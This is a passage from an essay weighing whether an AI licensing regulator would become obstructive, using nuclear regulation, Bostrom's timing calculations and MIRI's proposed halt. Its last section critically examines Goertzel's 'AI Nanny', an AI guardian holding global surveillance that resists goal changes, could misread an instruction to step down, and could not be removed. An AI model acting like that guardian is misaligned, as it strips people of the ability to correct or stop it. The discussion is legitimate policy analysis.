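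However, AI developers are much harder to overlook than the patients a delayed drug would have saved. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model knows exactly what it can't sell, and can demonstrate the model to senators. Officials are more likely to overlook projects that never start because investors expect a refusal, which is why the essay in Law & Liberty predicts that start-ups will suffer most. The imbalance in blame also doesn't prove that officials are wrong, because by the threshold formula they should fear wrongful approvals more than wrongful refusals if wrongful approvals would do far more harm.

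Nuclear licensing is the best evidence that requirements would accumulate, since each accident or lawsuit tended to add requirements and little removed them. The coalition's letter shows the same process starting in AI. In November, three members of the House outlined a bill that would add emergency powers to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the federal rules as a "floor", so states could keep adding their own.

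A licensing threshold can also become stricter without anyone changing it. Suppose the law requires a licence for any model trained with more than a certain number of computing operations, and training a model that large costs $100 million today. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. If it halves every two and a half, the same training will cost about $6 million in ten years, and a rule meant for a few giant companies will cover hundreds of small ones. Meanwhile, better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models below the threshold. The guardian would then examine more harmless projects and miss more dangerous ones.

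There are reasons to expect fewer requirements to accumulate than in nuclear power. The three state laws on frontier AI have so far converged, and developers have replaced costly filters with cheaper ones within a year. Reactors also run for decades, so a rule written for a 1970s plant can still apply today, while a test designed for one generation of AI models may soon be obsolete. This turnover protects a guardian more from outdated technical rules than from outdated procedure, since a requirement to hold a hearing or commission an audit applies to any model.

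### Could a guardian correct itself?

Law & Liberty describes a dilemma for anyone writing AI rules. A detailed code would soon be out of date. A vague standard, such as a duty to prevent unsafe research, would last longer but give officials so much discretion that investors could not predict what they would allow. The government would also struggle to hire people who understood the technology, because AI companies pay much more.

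Detailed rules lead to ossification if officials can't revise them quickly. A vague standard removes that procedural obstacle by letting officials change course whenever they like, but they may still never say yes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. Even officials who don't procrastinate might postpone forever if each new group of them is healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but is more concerned about an international body with broad discretion over timing.

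The same paper models a decision-maker who does respond to evidence. Nobody knows at first whether a finished system has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, a 99% chance or something in between. Researchers make it safer and run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. A system with an 80% risk fails four tests out of five, while one with a 10% risk passes nine out of ten. One test can hardly distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%, but a series of results can reveal the worst systems. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This does better than any launch date fixed in advance, but Bostrom notes that the tests are of little use if the people in charge won't let the results change their decision.

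Regulators can sometimes change their rules quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its rule on government-tested reactor designs in under seven months, and the European Union took only slightly longer to postpone its requirements for high-risk AI. In both cases, officials were easing requirements on companies and had strong political support. These cases are a problem for the six-premise argument because the pressure that could destroy an obstructive guardian could also make it reform. The guardian would collapse only if its procedures were too rigid to reform but its legal position was weak enough for opponents to overturn.

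### The cost of waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the best case that refusals would become very harmful. Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do. His reason is that about 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) might find ways to prevent most of those deaths.

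The simplest version of the calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they could expect about 1,400 years. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster, x, satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This gives a threshold of about 97%. The threshold formula gives the same result for a benefit of 1,360 extra years and a harm of 40 lost years. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33%.

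A guardian can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In the basic model, the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how fast the risk falls each year. For a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

The top row follows from the assumptions, though it looks reckless. If the risk falls by only 1% of its current level each year, waiting a year reduces it from 50% to 49.5%. During that year, 2.5% of people die of other causes, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. When research progresses quickly, a short wait achieves most of the possible reduction. Long delays are best only when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high.

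In later versions of the model, the timing of a pause seems to matter as much as its length. Researchers would probably learn most in the first months after they had a finished system to study, and less and less after that. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, a guardian that forbids training advanced models refuses at the wrong stage, and each further year of refusal achieves less than the one before.

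These results count only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, and Bostrom acknowledges that he argued this in earlier work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper makes many assumptions that could be wrong, but it also shows that a guardian has to decide whose lives its mission covers before anyone can say whether it is over-cautious.

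Bostrom gave UnHerd another reason not to wait too long. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which may also pose serious risks. Suppose each of the three technologies has a 10% chance of killing everyone. If AI arrives last, people have to survive all three, and the total risk is about 27%. If it arrives first and removes the other dangers, the risk is 10%. But if hurrying raised the risk from AI to 30%, it would be better to let AI come last.

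The premise also requires that those harmed by obstruction be able to respond. Most of the people in Bostrom's calculation can't, since someone who dies of cancer in 2035 won't know whether an AI model blocked in 2030 would have led to a cure. AI companies can respond, but the largest ones may not want to. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and Law & Liberty points out that established companies would find it easier to get licences than start-ups would. These rich, well-organised companies might support a guardian that mainly kept out their competitors.

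### Bypassing or abolishing the guardian

Barnett compares a country that stayed out of an AI ban to a tax haven. Governments lose a lot of revenue to tax havens but have failed to get rid of them, and a country that developed advanced AI alone could gain far more than a tax haven. Enforcement would also become harder each year. Barnett estimated that training an AI as capable as a person might eventually take only about 10^24 computing operations, an amount that cost around $1 million in 2023. To stop everyone who could afford that, governments might need something like a worldwide police state.

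Others in the same debate think much less control would be enough. Governments and professional bodies have held back vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers and human cloning without controlling the rest of society. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so officials would have few places to watch. If the field stalled, investors and researchers would move to other work, and algorithms would improve more slowly.

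These examples show that a halt can last several decades, but few of the technologies involved offered a country a decisive advantage over its rivals. Weapons are a closer comparison, and the evidence there is mixed. Only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret.

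A government could also bypass its own guardian. Bostrom warns that a pause with a national security exemption would push AI work into the military, where it would be less open and safety research perhaps less competent. The Energy Department's test reactors similarly run without an NRC licence.

### Is nuclear power a fair comparison?

Effective altruists have argued over how much nuclear power can teach us about AI. One was tired of hearing that regulators killed nuclear power and would do the same to AI, because the design of electricity markets may have mattered as much as the rules. Another replied that regulation had played a huge part. The sceptic then said that for AI to follow the same path, changing rules would have to interrupt training runs halfway through and make AI more expensive than human workers. Engineers would then have to leave the industry and take with them the knowledge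 of how to build models cheaply. The sceptic wasn't sure whether anyone meant the comparison this literally, and thought vaccine trials were a better example of rules that hold back progress.

The sceptic was right that a slogan about nuclear power proves little, since the unbuilt reactors of the 2010s had licences. But nuclear power is a useful comparison for how a licensing body behaves, even if AI doesn't fail in the same way and the two industries have little else in common. Some of the differences can be weighed one at a time.

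Utilities that couldn't get a reactor quickly could burn coal or gas, so for decades they had little reason to fight the NRC. If a new AI model were blocked, customers could keep using the old ones as a partial substitute, but the developer would have nothing else to sell. AI companies are also richer and better organised than the reactor start-ups that helped change the NRC's position. Opponents of state AI laws tried to override them before any had taken effect.

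Competition between countries adds to the pressure. A new reactor in China does not harm an American utility, but a more powerful Chinese model could threaten American companies and the American military. Law & Liberty makes this a central objection to licensing. International rules could reduce the problem, but the historian Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that countries took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the International Atomic Energy Agency. They adopted the controls that governments would accept, not the most foolproof ones. States also controlled most of the dangerous technology then, whereas private companies lead in AI.

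These differences make opponents more likely to overthrow an obstructive AI guardian, and to do so sooner than they moved against the NRC. They also make the guardian less likely to become that obstructive. A body that has to defend its refusals against powerful companies and worried generals may end up approving too much.

### Two guardians compared

The last premise, that the world ends up less safe, depends partly on how many dangerous projects a guardian stops and how likely it is to be abolished. Suppose a strict guardian stops 95% of dangerous projects but has a 10% chance of being abolished at the end of each year. A milder one stops 80% and has a 1% chance. After abolition, nothing stops any project. The table shows the average share of dangerous projects stopped.

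| Period | Strict guardian | Milder guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 90% | 80% |
| 5 years | 78% | 78% |
| 20 years | 42% | 73% |

For the first two years, the strict guardian protects people better because it will probably still exist. After five years, the two protect people almost equally well. Over twenty years, the milder guardian does much better, since the strict one has about a 12% chance of surviving that long.

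This result depends mostly on the invented chances of abolition. If the strict guardian's chance were below about 2.9% a year, it would come out ahead even over twenty years. Stopping more dangerous projects also doesn't have to make abolition more likely. Companies are angry mostly about refusals of harmless projects, and a guardian with better tests could refuse fewer of those while still stopping 95% of the dangerous ones. The history of other regulators also suggests that their survival depends less on how much they refuse than on who wants them to survive.

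Assuming that abolition leaves no protection may be too pessimistic. When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited its staff and rules. If each guardian's successor stopped two thirds of dangerous projects, the strict and milder guardians would do about equally well over twenty years.

A regulator that misses a bad drug can withdraw it and do better next time, but nobody can withdraw an AI system that has escaped human control and killed everyone. If a single miss is final, the right measure is the chance of getting through the whole period without one, not an average. That chance depends on how often dangerous projects come along.

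| Chance of no miss | Strict guardian | Milder guardian |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous project every year, over 2 years | 81% | 63% |
| One dangerous project every year, over 20 years | 5% | 1% |
| A 10% chance of one each year, over 2 years | 98% | 96% |
| A 10% chance of one each year, over 20 years | 37% | 61% |

If a dangerous project arrives every year, the strict guardian is safer over any period. The milder one lets through one dangerous project in five, so it will probably fail within four years, long before its greater chance of survival can help. If dangerous projects are rare, it matters most that the guardian still exists when one arrives, so the milder one is safer over twenty years.

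People who expect dangerous projects to be frequent therefore have good reason to choose the strict guardian, even if strictness makes abolition more likely. But if such projects are frequent, neither guardian is adequate for twenty years. The strict one could at best give researchers a few more years, which would be very valuable if they used the time to make AI safe, but of little value otherwise.

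### When near-total refusal is the mission

Supporters of a long halt argue that a guardian can refuse almost everything without having decayed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. If so, a guardian would be right to refuse every such attempt, and by the threshold formula even a small chance of everyone dying could justify most of those refusals.

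MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to bring this about. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until AI development could go ahead without the risks of extinction, war and misuse.

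This reply answers the objection that many refusals amount to obstruction, as long as the guardian still judges projects on their merits and leaves harmless applications alone. The halt also needs an end condition that somebody could meet. If "without these risks" meant no risk at all, the guardian would face the problem the Environmental Protection Agency had with vinyl chloride, for which the only certainly safe limit was zero. If it meant a low risk, someone would have to set a threshold and decide how to measure the risk. The treaty would let an international body change the restrictions, and Bostrom worries more about endless postponement when such a body has broad discretion over timing.

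Even MIRI doesn't want the halt to last for ever. The institute's Rob Bensinger wrote in 2022 that its leaders would regard never building advanced AI as the worst catastrophe in history. In statements reproduced in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bensinger calls too much caution a real risk, but a much smaller one than too little. Bensinger also expects that if humanity survives, it will probably have been over-cautious and taken far too long, because real institutions never get the amount of caution exactly right. Someone who believes this can accept that an AI guardian would err towards refusal and still want one.

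Bensinger and Bostrom therefore disagree mostly about probabilities. Bensinger thinks the danger from AI is very high and that stopping its development would be hard, so an accidental permanent halt seems unlikely to him. Bostrom worries more about other threats during a long wait and about public fear becoming permanent.

However, opponents can still evade or remove a guardian whose mission is correct. The Food and Drug Administration was right to refuse laetrile, but cancer patients went around the agency to get it. If the case for a halt is sound, its supporters have even more reason to worry about circumvention, and to let harmless projects through quickly so that fewer people want the guardian gone.

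### If the guardian is itself an AI

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed building an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would control a worldwide surveillance system and a large number of robots. This AI Nanny would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work while humanity figured out how to build something better. After at most 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

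Blame would influence an AI guardian less than a human regulator, because a machine has no career to protect. But its designers would decide how it weighed lost benefits against disasters, and their judgment might be as one-sided as any official's. The guardian could also impose more requirements without new rules, since almost any powerful technology might threaten its ability to do its job.

The premise about self-correction fits the AI Nanny best. Goertzel would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals, to stop it from turning against people. That inhibition would also make any mistakes in those goals very hard to fix. Goertzel proposes instructing it to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its instructions, but concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

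People might lose less from the AI Nanny's refusals than from a human guardian's, because it would also have to help abolish disease and scarcity. But they would have little chance of bypassing or abolishing it, since Goertzel designed it to be smarter than anyone who might try. An obstructive AI Nanny would therefore stay in place, as Barnett and Bostrom feared, rather than collapse and leave the world unprotected. The 200-year limit is meant to prevent this, but nobody could enforce it if the machine misread the instruction to step down. In the abstract of a later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel allows that people might even design one to prevent superintelligence for ever.

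Building an AI guardian safely may also be nearly as hard as the problem it is meant to postpone. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programmers would first have to solve most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence that reliably respects human interests. Goertzel thinks a machine that doesn't keep redesigning itself would be much easier to control. He may be right, but the machine would still have to follow its instructions correctly while holding more power than any government, and people could not safely test that by giving it the power.
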